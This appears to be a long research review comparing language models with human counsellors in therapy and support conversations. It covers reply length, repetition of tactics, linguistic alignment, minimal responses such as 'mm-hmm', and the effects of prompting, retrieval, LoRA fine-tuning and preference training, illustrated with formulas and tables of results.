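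Eleven raters, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, compared GPT-5.2's replies with the therapists' without knowing the source. They saw a summary of the session and up to ten preceding turns. On a scale from 1 to 7, their overall ratings averaged 5.3 for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 for the therapists. The widest gap was in collaboration (5.4 against 3.3), although the psychologists who read GPT-4's complete CBT sessions had criticised that model's collaboration.

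The models and prompts differed, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Kamber and colleagues also gave their models passages from ACT manuals and notes about the client. But they suspect that judging isolated text favoured the models, because a therapist's brief remark depends on tone, expression and what follows. Their models also never had to continue a conversation filled with their own 84-word turns, because each test point followed the real therapist's words.

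Long replies can also be impractical in typed chat. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), several novice counsellors found a model's suggested replies unrealistically long for live messaging. One pointed out that people can't type that quickly, and that long summaries suit a two-hour session better than a short one.

### The same tactics, turn after turn

Gueorguieva and colleagues' template described the order of tactics within single replies. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, used the same ten tactics to study repetition between replies. They analysed 322 conversations in which real people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and compared them with 50 conversations between people.

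Their measure, stickiness, is the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the supporter's next turn. Suppose a model validates, advises and informs in one turn, then validates, advises and asks a question in the next. Two of the first three tactics reappear, so the stickiness for that pair of turns is 2/3. Across the conversations, the models scored 0.50 to 0.56 and the human supporters 0.27.

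Some of this gap is almost inevitable, because the models gave advice in 64 to 89 per cent of their turns, depending on the model, and anything that common will often appear twice in a row. Zhan and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn had *not* contained it. The previous turn made a large difference for the models but little for human supporters, so the models repeated themselves more than their high rate of advice alone would produce. The users may explain part of this, because someone who wants practical help will probably ask for it in every message, and the human supporters were talking to different people.

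Software that compares the meaning of successive replies did not detect the repetition, and gave models and people almost the same scores. A model can suggest a walk, then a phone call, then an earlier bedtime, so each reply is about something new even though all three give advice. Users may still notice the repetition, since they were somewhat less willing to talk to the model again when a conversation had more of it (a correlation of −0.29).

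Repetition isn't always a fault. A counsellor who followed SAMHSA's advice to reflect more often than ask would get a high stickiness score for reflections. The models' pattern is more worrying because the tactics they overused, such as advice, were also the ones they repeated most.

Training can change the habit. Zhan and colleagues trained two small models with rewards for empathy and for using a different mix of tactics from the previous turn. Stickiness fell by 26 per cent in the larger model. Empathy scores rose by an average of 25 per cent across both, although these came from an LLM judge. The study's conversations come from GPT-4 and older models, so they don't show how repetitive current models are.

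### Who adapts to whom

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's words and style, which researchers call entrainment or alignment. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites research finding that therapists who match their clients' style more closely have better-attuned relationships with them, and that these clients report less distress after treatment.

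In *Using Linguistic Entrainment to Evaluate Large Language Models*, Kian, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) measured entrainment in conversations between GPT-3.5 and 26 university students. The students did short CBT exercises with a chatbot or robot on up to 15 days. The study excluded anyone with moderately severe or severe depression. The researchers compared these conversations with 39 transcripts of CBT sessions with trained therapists and 30 exchanges between peer supporters on Reddit.

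They used two measures. The first was LSM, which the client-simulation study had also used. For each type of function word, the usual formula is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two speakers' rates of use. If articles make up 6 per cent of a client's words and 4 per cent of a counsellor's, the score for articles is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The overall score is the average across the types. Swapping a and b gives the same result, so LSM shows how similar two speakers are but not which of them adapted.

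The second measure, normalised conversational linguistic distance (nCLiD), assesses how closely the counsellor follows the client, but not the reverse. For each client turn, it finds the distance to the closest match in meaning among the counsellor's next few turns. After "I can't face ringing my sister", the reply "You dread that phone call" would be close and "Exercise improves sleep" would be far away. The software averages these distances and divides by a factor that allows for similarity the two speakers would have had anyway, for instance because they were discussing a set topic. A lower score means the counsellor stays closer to the client.

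| Conversations with | LSM (higher is closer) | nCLiD (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| CBT therapists | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Reddit peer supporters | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

GPT-3.5 came last on both. The therapists' lead over the peers was statistically reliable only for nCLiD.

To check that nCLiD detects responsiveness, Kian and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's replies with replies it had written in other conversations. The score worsened only from 0.335 to 0.346, while the difference between GPT-3.5 and the therapists was about 0.05, several times larger. The substituted replies came from similar exercises, so some would have fitted by chance. Even so, much of the gap between the groups probably has little to do with responsiveness. The therapists were speaking, the students were typing, and the Reddit users were writing posts. The researchers acknowledge that these differences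 could affect the results.

Students whose conversations had higher LSM scores were much more engaged in the exercises. This doesn't show that matching made them engage, because engaged students write full sentences, which contain more function words and so look more like GPT-3.5's.

*AI counsellors exaggerate linguistic qualities of human counsellors* examined how clients adapt to counsellors, rather than the reverse. It compared written Chinese conversations between hundreds of pairs of clients and human counsellors with thousands of conversations between clients and AI counsellors. Both kinds of counsellor wrote predictable messages and expressed positive sentiments, but the AI counsellors took some of these traits further. Clients aligned more with the AI than with human counsellors, even where the two behaved differently.

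The two findings are compatible because Kian and colleagues used nCLiD to measure how closely the counsellor followed the client, whereas the Chinese study measured how closely the client followed the counsellor. A model could keep its usual style while the person typing to it gradually adopts that style. Participants in the Chinese study all wrote, so it avoids comparing speech with text, but its language, models and users differ from those in the American study.

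It isn't clear whether clients benefit from aligning their language with a model's. The alignment may mean that they feel at ease. It may also mean that a wordy model supplies most of the words in the conversation, including those for the client's own feelings. A counsellor would usually want to adopt the client's words instead, for example by saying "knot" after the client describes a "knot" in the stomach.

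### What only a live client can show

Simulated clients are easier to counsel than most real ones. The experts who read the Japanese sessions found the clients overly compliant and repetitive. The clients seldom resisted, hesitated or expressed negative feelings, and often accepted suggestions without qualification. Such clients have no ambivalence to explore, so a directive counsellor would do well with them and a patient one might look inefficient.

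Replayed transcripts contain real ambivalence, but the client was responding to somebody other than the model. A replay can show that the model missed a cue or talked for too long, but not whether the client would have opened up, changed the subject or logged off. Neither method can measure whether a person feels better the following week.

Real people also have preferences about talking to a machine. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human listener, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had chosen the AI. Getting their choice made no significant difference to those who talked to a human. The listeners weren't necessarily counsellors, and five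 minutes is too short for repeated advice to become tiresome. But a simulated client rating the same conversations would have had no such preference unless the researchers wrote one into its profile.

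## How far instructions and retrieved examples close the gap

Prompts shaped much of what the models did in these conversations. Baldo and colleagues instructed their models to explore specifics, and when the models continued a clinician's session, they asked questions more than twice as often as the clinician. A better prompt might therefore bring a model closer to counsellors, and perhaps a general-purpose model only needs instructions describing what counsellors do. Minimal responses such as "I see" are a good test of this idea, because any model can produce them but training makes models tend towards fuller replies.

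### Telling a model to say less

Qi first counted minimal responses in seven collections of counselling conversations. A program selected counsellor turns of up to 10 words in English, or 15 characters in Chinese and Japanese, after which the client kept talking, and excluded questions, suggestions, greetings and thanks. Qi then used GPT-5.4-mini to identify which of the remaining turns, in context, only signalled listening ("mm-hmm") or briefly acknowledged a feeling ("that was frustrating"). Qi checked samples from the three human collections by hand and agreed with more than 94 per cent of the labels.

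| Collection | Who wrote the counsellor's side | Counsellor turns | Minimal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI (English, face to face) | People | 4,859 | 1,005 (20.7%) |
| KokoroChat (Japanese, text) | People | 237,735 | 11,302 (4.8%) |
| PsyDial-D4 (Chinese, text) | People | 90,031 | 3,639 (4.0%) |
| SmileChat (Chinese) | Language model | 309,698 | 69 |
| CACTUS (English) | Language model | 491,304 | 3 |
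| PsyDTCorpus (Chinese) | Language model | 86,054 | 1 |
| CPsyCounD (Chinese) | Language model | 24,220 | 1 |

The four synthetic collections have 74 minimal responses in about 911,000 turns. Questions are far more common in them. In CPsyCounD, 44 per cent of counsellor turns end with a question mark, and in PsyDTCorpus 67 per cent do.

Qi then chose 883 points at which a human counsellor had given a minimal response, and had models write the next turn from the conversation so far. A general prompt told the model only that it was a professional counsellor and should write the next reply. A more specific prompt told it to rely mainly on a short response such as "Mm-hmm" while the client was expressing emotions or describing experiences, and to add nothing else. These are the shares of replies that were minimal responses:

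| Language | Model | General prompt | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 97% |
| Chinese | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 24% |
| Japanese | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 82% |
| Japanese | Llama-3.1-Swallow | 3% | 35% |
| English | Llama-3 | 0% | 95% |

GPT-5.4 was among the strongest commercial models when Qi ran the test. In Chinese, the instruction cut its average reply from 132 characters to fewer than 9. The model could evidently already give minimal responses, but telling it to act as a professional counsellor wasn't enough to elicit them.

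The other models are much smaller, and two of the three often failed to follow the instruction. Llama-3 did far better in English, possibly because AnnoMI comes from recorded speech. Qi points out that AnnoMI's transcripts often mark an unfinished sentence with a hyphen, a cue that the client hasn't finished. GPT-5.4 was not tested in English.

Qi also tested four models fine-tuned for counselling, without giving them the specific instruction. SoulChat2.0 and MindChat, which were trained on synthetic conversations, gave minimal responses 0 and 0.4 per cent of the time. PsyDial-Pi4 and KokoroChat-Full were trained on human counsellors' conversations and reached 13 and 83 per cent. Qi had retrained these two without the test conversations, so they couldn't have memorised the answers.

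The Japanese results allow a direct comparison of instruction and fine-tuning, because KokoroChat-Full is a version of Llama-3.1-Swallow fine-tuned on counsellors' role-played sessions. The instruction raised the small model's rate from 3 to 35 per cent, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 83 per cent. GPT-5.4 reached practically the same rate as the fine-tuned model with an instruction alone.

Training on human conversations doesn't guarantee this result, though. Minimal responses are almost as common in PsyDial-D4 as in KokoroChat, yet PsyDial-Pi4 rarely gave them. Most of the Chinese responses are short empathic remarks, while most of the Japanese ones are stock listening signals, which may be easier to learn. The two models also had different starting points and training settings, so the cause is unclear.

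### Knowing when to say less

The test can't detect overuse, because every point in it called for a minimal response. A program that typed "I see" after every message would have scored 100 per cent. This is a serious limitation, because the specific instruction applied whenever a client expressed emotions or described experiences, which clients do for much of a session. KokoroChat's counsellors wrote about 36 turns per session, of which Qi counted fewer than two as minimal responses. A model that took the instruction literally might give a dozen. Qi warns that a counsellor who keeps saying "Hmm" can seem mechanical or irritating.

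Qi concludes that strong models can produce minimal responses but struggle to judge when they are appropriate. The first claim is well supported. The second rests on GPT-5.4 giving no minimal responses under the general prompt, but it may have treated that prompt as a request for a full reply. A test of timing would need to explain that minimal responses are welcome, then mix these 883 points with others where the counsellor asked a question or explained something. Researchers could then count how often the model gave a minimal response where the counsellor didn't, and how often it failed to give one where the counsellor did.

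KokoroChat-Full has not passed such a test either, but it learned from whole sessions in which counsellors gave a minimal response at some points and a fuller reply at others. The written instruction used one sentence to describe when to give a minimal response.

### Judges that mark down brevity

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored each reply in two ways. For quality, they used criteria from earlier research: comprehensiveness out of 2, professionalism and authenticity out of 3 each, and safety out of 1. The average of the four can't exceed 2.25. They also estimated, from 0 to 5, how likely the reply was to interrupt the client. The results for the Chinese conversations were:

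| Replies by | Quality (higher is better) | Interruption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, general prompt | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.4, specific instruction | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Human counsellors | 0.46 | 0.12 |

GPT-5.4's quality score was nearly perfect when it was most likely to interrupt, and fell by more than four fifths when it wrote like the counsellors. A three-word reply is bound to score badly for comprehensiveness, but the judges also gave the human counsellors 0.59 out of 3 for authenticity, compared with 2.97 for GPT-5.4's long replies. Across all models, prompts and languages, quality and interruption had a correlation of 0.89.

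The judges saw all the replies to a message side by side, which may have exaggerated the contrast. The interruption scores also depend heavily on length, and the judges could see from the client's next message that the client had more to say. No counsellor or client rated the replies. Even so, a developer who used this quality score to choose a prompt would reject the one that made GPT-5.4 most like the human counsellors. In *CounselBench*, LLM judges were too lenient towards therapists' poor answers, so LLM judges don't always underrate human replies.

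### Instructions that overshoot

Longer instructions can cause the opposite problem, making a model use a skill far more often than a counsellor would. The prompt in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* explained the aims, stages and skills of motivational interviewing at length. It also warned that ending every reply with a question can seem mechanical. Ten models used this prompt to rewrite the therapist's side of 96 practice transcripts, and eight reached at least "fair" competence on all four main measures in Moyers and colleagues' coding scheme.

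The three best models then did the same with 34 real sessions. At least 96 per cent of their reflections were complex, compared with 39 per cent of the psychiatrist's. They offered at least 2.8 reflections for every question, while the psychiatrist offered 1.2. Higher figures are better on both measures under the coding scheme, so the models outscored the psychiatrist.

In one session, a client whose father had been an alcoholic said that he never drank or smoked until he graduated, and was more into sports. The psychiatrist replied, "Okay." Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that he had made "a very conscious choice" to take a different path from his father. This is a reasonable complex reflection, but the client hadn't described a choice, and the model offered similar reflections at nearly every turn. The researchers acknowledge that "yeah" can be more helpful than a complex reflection but scores nothing,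 so the models' lead may be an artefact of the scoring.

Two other psychiatrists tried to tell the human transcripts from the models' and were right 56 per cent of the time. They would have been right 67 per cent of the time if they had always guessed that a model wrote the transcript. However, they saw only the practice transcripts, not the sessions in which the psychiatrist said "Okay". She had rewritten her lines in the practice transcripts, with unlimited time, to follow the method as closely as possible, so the models were hard to distinguish from a person writing textbook answers.

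Baldo and colleagues' models asked too many questions, while these models used too many reflections. Both prompts strongly influenced the models' responses, but neither led them to balance questions and reflections as a counsellor would.

### Making the model choose a move first

Baldo and colleagues put definitions of their ten moves in the prompt, but this did little to correct that balance. They then turned each move into a tool, a function that the model could call before replying. For example, the model could call the tool for "inquiry" or "shared understanding" and then write a reply that made that move. This roughly halved the average gap between the models' and clinicians' rates of each move, without any fine-tuning. GPT 5.6 Terra's gap shrank to little more than a quarter of its original size, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed least.

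Baldo and colleagues also compared individual turns, because a model can match the overall mix of moves without making them at the right time. They gave the models four attempts at each turn and checked whether any attempt made the move that most expert annotators had seen in the clinician's reply. On this generous test, the tools modestly raised the share of turns with a match, from 55 to 63 per cent. When the models led the session, teaching a skill still made up at most 2 per cent of their moves, although clinicians did it in 8 per cent of their turns.

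Tools may work better than a list because they make the model choose a move before it starts writing. In *Steering the Compass*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models pick one of eight CBT strategies before each reply, and all the models tested came closer to the reference replies. But Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote those references, so the study doesn't show that the models came closer to human counsellors. A wider choice of moves could also help, since *HEART* (2026) found that models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while human supporters used a more balanced range.

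### Prompting against fine-tuning

Few studies compare an instruction with fine-tuning on the same model. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, did so for moments when a client argues against changing, for instance by saying that everyone at university drinks. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor should accept the client's position without arguing, but keep the possibility of change open. Chen and colleagues took 142 such moments from AnnoMI and had versions of Qwen3-8B reply. An LLM judge compared each reply with the original model's, so 50 per cent means no difference:

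| Change to Qwen3-8B | Respects the client better | Keeps to the goal better |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 81% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 52% | 35% |
| Preference training against confrontation | 61% | 40% |

The instruction made the model much more respectful. It also made the model slightly worse at keeping to the goal, but that difference could be due to chance. Both kinds of training made the model worse at keeping to the goal. For example, when a client played down drinking five or six beers in an evening, the model replied "That's a good point" after preference training, while the original model had said that this could still be binge drinking.

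Chen and colleagues trained the model on only 298 moments, so it might have done better with more. Three people with counselling training agreed poorly on absolute scores, but when a majority of them preferred one reply, the judge chose the same one 71 to 76 per cent of the time. The result shows that a little fine-tuning can be worse than a clear instruction, at least for a model that already handles most of these moments well.

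Lee, Zhou and Sun (2026), in *PromptSense*, reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. Their system first runs the user's message through a classifier that estimates the person's mental state, emotion and mood. It adds these estimates to the prompt, either as numbers or as phrases such as "very high", and asks for a warm reply of up to five sentences. They tried this on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on a version fine-tuned with 2,612 Counsel Chat conversations, and on a version trained further with feedback from another model. Three LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 10:

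| Version | No added estimates | Estimates in words | Estimates in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.73 | 8.83 | 8.85 |
| Fine-tuned on Counsel Chat | 8.68 | 8.80 | 8.77 |
| Further trained with AI feedback | 8.74 | 8.84 | 8.84 |

Unlike the fine-tuning, the prompts raised every score, but the best and worst versions are only 0.17 apart on a ten-point scale. One of the judges had also provided the feedback used in training. It also isn't clear that the estimates of the user's mental state helped. In one sample prompt, that state is 78.45 per cent "self.offmychest", a label taken from a Reddit forum.

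The fine-tuning in *PromptSense* was also a poor test of what models can learn from counsellors' text. The training data came from Counsel Chat, whose therapists' answers scored poorly in *CounselBench*. Lee and colleagues then tested the models on everyday conversations from another dataset and scored them on empathy, helpfulness, clarity, relevance and safety, so a model could have moved closer to a counsellor's style without scoring higher.

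### Looking up guidance or examples

Retrieval, which adds relevant stored text to the prompt, is another way to guide a model without fine-tuning. Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, tried this with 26 short tutorials by therapists on CBT. They transcribed 17 sessions from YouTube in which licensed professionals treated clients played by actors. Five small models then wrote the therapist's next line, either from the conversation alone or with the three most relevant tutorial passages. GPT-4o scored six therapy skills from 0 to 6, which average out as follows:

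| Writer | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.82 | 2.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.24 | 2.79 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.08 | 2.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.43 | 1.98 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Therapists | 3.61 | – |

Retrieval helped GPT-4o-mini slightly and made the other four models worse. It hardly changed how closely the models' wording matched the therapists'. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models already had enough knowledge of CBT, which is consistent with the amount of public teaching material on it. But the versions with retrieval were given only the last three turns of the conversation, while the others were given all of it, so the missing history probably caused some of the decline.

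Tutorials also describe therapy without showing how brief a therapist's reply can be. In one session, a client talked about keeping up hope while doing exhausting work with children. The therapist answered, "It's difficult to get through." GPT-4o-mini, given the tutorials and a prompt asking for a concise reply, praised the client's belief in resilience and asked which strategies had worked. It asked a follow-up question almost every time, so it scored 1.95 for exploring the client's feelings on a scale of 0 to 2, while the therapists scored 0.91.

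Retrieved conversations might teach style better than tutorials do, because they contain replies to imitate. Al Kafi, Moni and Banshal (2026), in *Reasoning Over Recall*, used a collection of more than 510,000 turns, which mixed real counselling sessions with community conversations and synthetic dialogues. Four models answered 50 test messages with the closest matches in their prompts, and an LLM judge and three students rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5:

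| Model | Type | LLM judge | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | General-purpose | 3.72 | 3.65 |
| Phi-3-Mini | General-purpose | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| MentalHealthBot | Fine-tuned LLaMA-2 | 3.26 | 3.15 |
| TherapyBot | Fine-tuned LLaMA-2 | 3.24 | 3.10 |

Al Kafi and colleagues conclude that strong general reasoning matters more than fine-tuning on mental health text when a model can look things up. They report that the fine-tuned models often did not use the retrieved conversations and instead gave stock suggestions such as breathing exercises. Phi-3-Mini was the only model to fail any safety checks, on two of its 50 replies (4 per cent).

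The judge was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, essentially the same model as the winner, and LLM judges can favour writing like their own. The students put the models in the same order, so this bias probably doesn't explain the ranking. But the students weren't clinicians, and they rated how empathetic a reply seemed, which doesn't show how closely it resembled a counsellor's.

A bigger problem is that both fine-tuned models started from LLaMA-2, which is older than the two general-purpose models. Fine-tuning might have improved LLaMA-2's scores, but not enough to make up for the older starting point. Al Kafi and colleagues didn't test LLaMA-2 without fine-tuning, so their scores can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the age of the model. It's also unclear whether the retrieved conversations improved any model's replies, because every model received them.

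## Fine-tuning on counsellors' conversations

Al Kafi and colleagues' comparison couldn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the models' age. A cleaner test is to fine-tune one model on counsellors' sessions and compare it with the original. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did this with conversations from Sahar, an Israeli suicide-prevention chatline that works in Hebrew and Arabic. Sahar's counsellors are volunteers trained by licensed clinicians, and a therapist is on duty during each shift. The fine-tuned model only suggests replies, which a counsellor can use, change or ignore.

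### From chat log to training example

At the end of each chat, Sahar's counsellors rate from 1 to 5 how well they were able to help. To find conversations worth imitating, Astrin and colleagues selected 1,000 chats in each language that were rated 4 or 5, and used 800 for training and 200 for testing. The counsellors were rating their own work, and some may have given a 5 because the client was easy to help.

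The researchers then removed identifying details. They used one program to find personal and health information in the Hebrew chats, another to find names in the Arabic ones, and a set of search patterns to catch what the programs missed, such as local phone numbers.

Next, they cut each chat into training examples, one for each counsellor turn. The input is the conversation up to that point, and the target is what the counsellor wrote next. The 800 Hebrew chats became 12,100 examples and the 800 Arabic chats became 9,970.

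Some projects leave out the conversation history. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) describes a published training set of 28,434 pairs, each with one client message and one reply. A model could learn from such pairs how counsellors phrase a reflection, but not that they avoid offering another after four in a row.

During training, the model predicts the counsellor's reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token the counsellor used. Suppose the counsellor wrote "You dread that call" and the model gave "dread" a probability of 0.05. The loss for that word is 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.6.

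Astrin and colleagues computed the loss only on the counsellor's words, a technique called masking. The model still uses the client's messages to predict the reply, but it isn't trained to write like a distressed client.

Astrin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. Adjusting all the weights takes a lot of memory, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to add to them. A typical table of weights might have 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin tables, one of 4,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,000. Multiplied together, they give a full-sized correction, but they contain only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The 8 is called the "rank", and it is the value the researchers used. The fine-tuning ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes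 of memory.

### Closer to the counsellors, especially in Arabic

Astrin and colleagues compared CARE, the fine-tuned model, with the original Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. All four received the same prompt, with instructions to listen, validate feelings, ask open questions and avoid diagnoses. The models wrote replies at about 3,000 points in the test chats for each language, and software compared each reply with the counsellor's.

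Some of the measures count shared words or shared pairs of neighbouring words. Perplexity measures style more generally, by how predictable a text is to a language model. The researchers trained a small model, GPT-2, on nothing but Sahar counsellors' messages, so text that resembles those messages should surprise it less. The formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the small model gives to each one. Suppose a reply has four tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is therefore 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens at each step.

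| Measure | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew: overlap in words (0–1) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Hebrew: overlap in word pairs (0–1) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Hebrew: perplexity (lower is closer) | 3.52 | 4.94 | 4.33 | 3.34 |
| Arabic: overlap in words (0–1) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Arabic: overlap in word pairs (0–1) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
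| Arabic: perplexity (lower is closer) | 7.24 | 6.87 | 6.80 | 2.63 |

CARE was closest to the counsellors on every measure. But its Hebrew perplexity was only 5 per cent lower than that of the original Gemma, which already did much better than Llama and Qwen, so the choice of starting model affected Hebrew perplexity more than fine-tuning did. Small differences per token add up over a reply. At these rates, a 20-token reply from CARE would be about three times as probable as one from Gemma in Hebrew, and about 600 million times as probable in Arabic, under a model of Sahar's style.

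Part of the Arabic gain may come from learning dialect rather than counselling. Spoken Arabic has many dialects, and people often type as they speak, while general-purpose models may default to the formal written language. A model that learned the counsellors' dialect would have a much lower perplexity even if its counselling did not change.

The overlap in word pairs also suggests that CARE learned set phrases. In Arabic, this overlap is nearly as high as the overlap in single words, so most of the shared words must have come in sequences. Chatline counsellors probably greet people and close conversations in much the same way each time. Set phrases are part of a service's register, but they are the easiest part to copy.

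To compare the purpose of replies as well as their wording, the researchers sorted them into reflection, prompting (questions and other encouragement to say more), suggestion and neutral. CARE's reply was of the same type as the counsellor's in 53 per cent of Hebrew cases and 74 per cent of Arabic ones, significantly more often than any of the other three models. CARE's training data did not include these labels, so it must have learned something about when counsellors use each type from the chats.

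These percentages are hard to interpret, though. The paper doesn't report how common each type was, so a model that always wrote the most common type might also have scored well. The program that sorted the replies learned from labels by the original Gemma, which was poor at recognising suggestions (an F1 score of 0.49 against a psychologist's labels). The program also gave each reply only one label, so a general-purpose model that reflects, advises and asks a question in one long message can match the counsellor on only one of the three.

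The sample replies show the change more clearly. When a client was in deep distress, the original Gemma recommended a mental health professional or praised the client's self-awareness. CARE wrote "I hear how helpless you feel in the face of social anxiety", then asked the client to think of one thing that would make them happy now. The quoted sentence is a recognisable reflection, but the question might come too soon for someone who has just described feeling helpless. Gemma's advice to see a professional might have been right for some of Sahar's clients.

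Nobody rated the replies, so the study doesn't show whether counsellors would want to send them. The test chats came from the same service as the training chats, and probably from some of the same volunteers, so training on Sahar's chats might not bring a model closer to the language of counsellors elsewhere. Astrin and colleagues also don't report the perplexity of the counsellors' own test replies, so we can't tell whether CARE's replies still fall short of the counsellors' style or have become more stereotyped than the counsellors' own.

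The comparison also used weak baselines. Sahar's privacy rules kept the chats off commercial servers, so the test left out the leading commercial models. The shared prompt included no sample replies and didn't mention length, although a single instruction about brevity had made GPT-5.4's replies far shorter in Qi's experiment. CARE shows that fine-tuning beats a general prompt on a medium-sized open model, but it didn't test fine-tuning against a good prompt on a strong model.

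### Training on better and worse replies

Imitation treats every reply in the training data as equally good. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses pairs of replies to the same message, one marked better and one worse. It is a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β ln[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

Here y₁ is the better reply and y₂ the worse one, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The function σ(d) is 1/(1 + e^−d), which reward models also use to turn a difference in scores into a chance of being preferred. The parameter β sets how strongly a change in probability counts.

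Suppose a client says she can't face ringing her sister. The better reply is a reflection and the worse one is a list of tips. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the reflection 100 times as likely as before and the tips one-hundredth as likely, with β at 0.1, the expression in brackets is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 4.6, or 0.92. σ(0.92) is about 0.72, and the loss falls to 0.34. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it would also fall if both replies became less likely, provided that the likelihood of the tips fell by a larger factor.

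Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, used DPO on a dataset called PsychoCounsel-Preference. They collected 26,483 client messages, many of them from public question-and-answer sites, and had language models from a pool of 20 write four replies to each. Counsellors wrote none of the replies. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles that the researchers had developed with professors of social work and psychiatry. The principles are empathy, relevance, clarity, safety, and whether the reply helps clients explore their feelings, supports their autonomy and suits their readiness to change. Two replies became a training pair if their average scores differed by at least one point.

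The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on these pairs. In a second version, the model repeatedly wrote eight new replies to a message, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO continued on those. These are the shares of test messages on which each version beat GPT-4o:

| Version of Llama 3 | Any length | Similar length to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 19% |
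| DPO on the dataset | 73% | 49% |
| Repeated DPO on new replies | 87% | 77% |

GPT-4o judged the replies and had also scored the training data, so Llama was trained to write replies that its later judge would score highly. Longer replies also helped, since every version did worse when its replies had to be about as short as GPT-4o's. However, GPT-4o was choosing Llama's replies over its own, so a bias towards its own writing can't explain the result.

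Two therapists hired by the researchers compared 200 pairs of replies and also preferred the trained model. Among replies of similar length, they chose it for encouraging self-exploration in 94 per cent of cases and for empathy in 77 per cent. But with no limit on length, they found GPT-4o clearer 80 per cent of the time. The improvement in counselling moves therefore looks real, at least in single replies and compared with a model from 2024.

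The trained model doesn't sound much like a counsellor in a chat, though. The paper's sample reply is to someone who had feared that people were trying to poison them and that family members would kill them. In well over 150 words, it acknowledges the person's distress and courage at length, asks three questions, and offers to look for patterns and work on grounding techniques. A counsellor might do any of these things, but rarely all in one message.

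The dataset also provides some evidence on the earlier argument that general preference training pulls models away from counselling. Skywork, a highly ranked general reward model, agreed with the counselling labels on only 57.9 per cent of test pairs, where chance would give 50. A reward model of the same size trained on the counselling pairs agreed on 97.8 per cent. A much larger general model from Nvidia reached 87.3 per cent without such training, so general and counselling preferences don't necessarily conflict.

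### When a model rewrites the sessions

Preparing transcripts of real sessions for training can remove most of their register. *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) began with 378 transcripts of sessions in which health coaches supported people caring for a dying relative. The transcripts were private and full of hesitations, so the researchers used a small language model to summarise each page as one question and one answer. They then discarded exchanges of fewer than 40 words, which left 6,338, and added 9,775 generated with GPT-3.5.

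A language model wrote the sentences in the dataset from transcripts of real coaches. Answers in both halves of the dataset average at least 235 words, whereas turns in the German therapy sessions that Kamber and colleagues studied averaged about 17. This process could not preserve minimal responses or a two-line reflection followed by the client's correction.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on the rewritten sessions, the synthetic exchanges or both. The models then answered 200 questions from online forums, and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro scored the answers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as active listening and empathy. These are the average scores for four of the seven:

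| Starting model | Not fine-tuned | Rewritten sessions | Synthetic exchanges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (pretrained only) | 4.02 | 7.66 | 7.87 | 7.83 |
| Mistral (pretrained only) | 6.32 | 7.78 | 7.92 | 7.87 |
| Mistral Instruct | 7.99 | 7.76 | 8.04 | 7.89 |
| Zephyr (assistant) | 7.63 | 7.80 | 7.89 | 7.90 |

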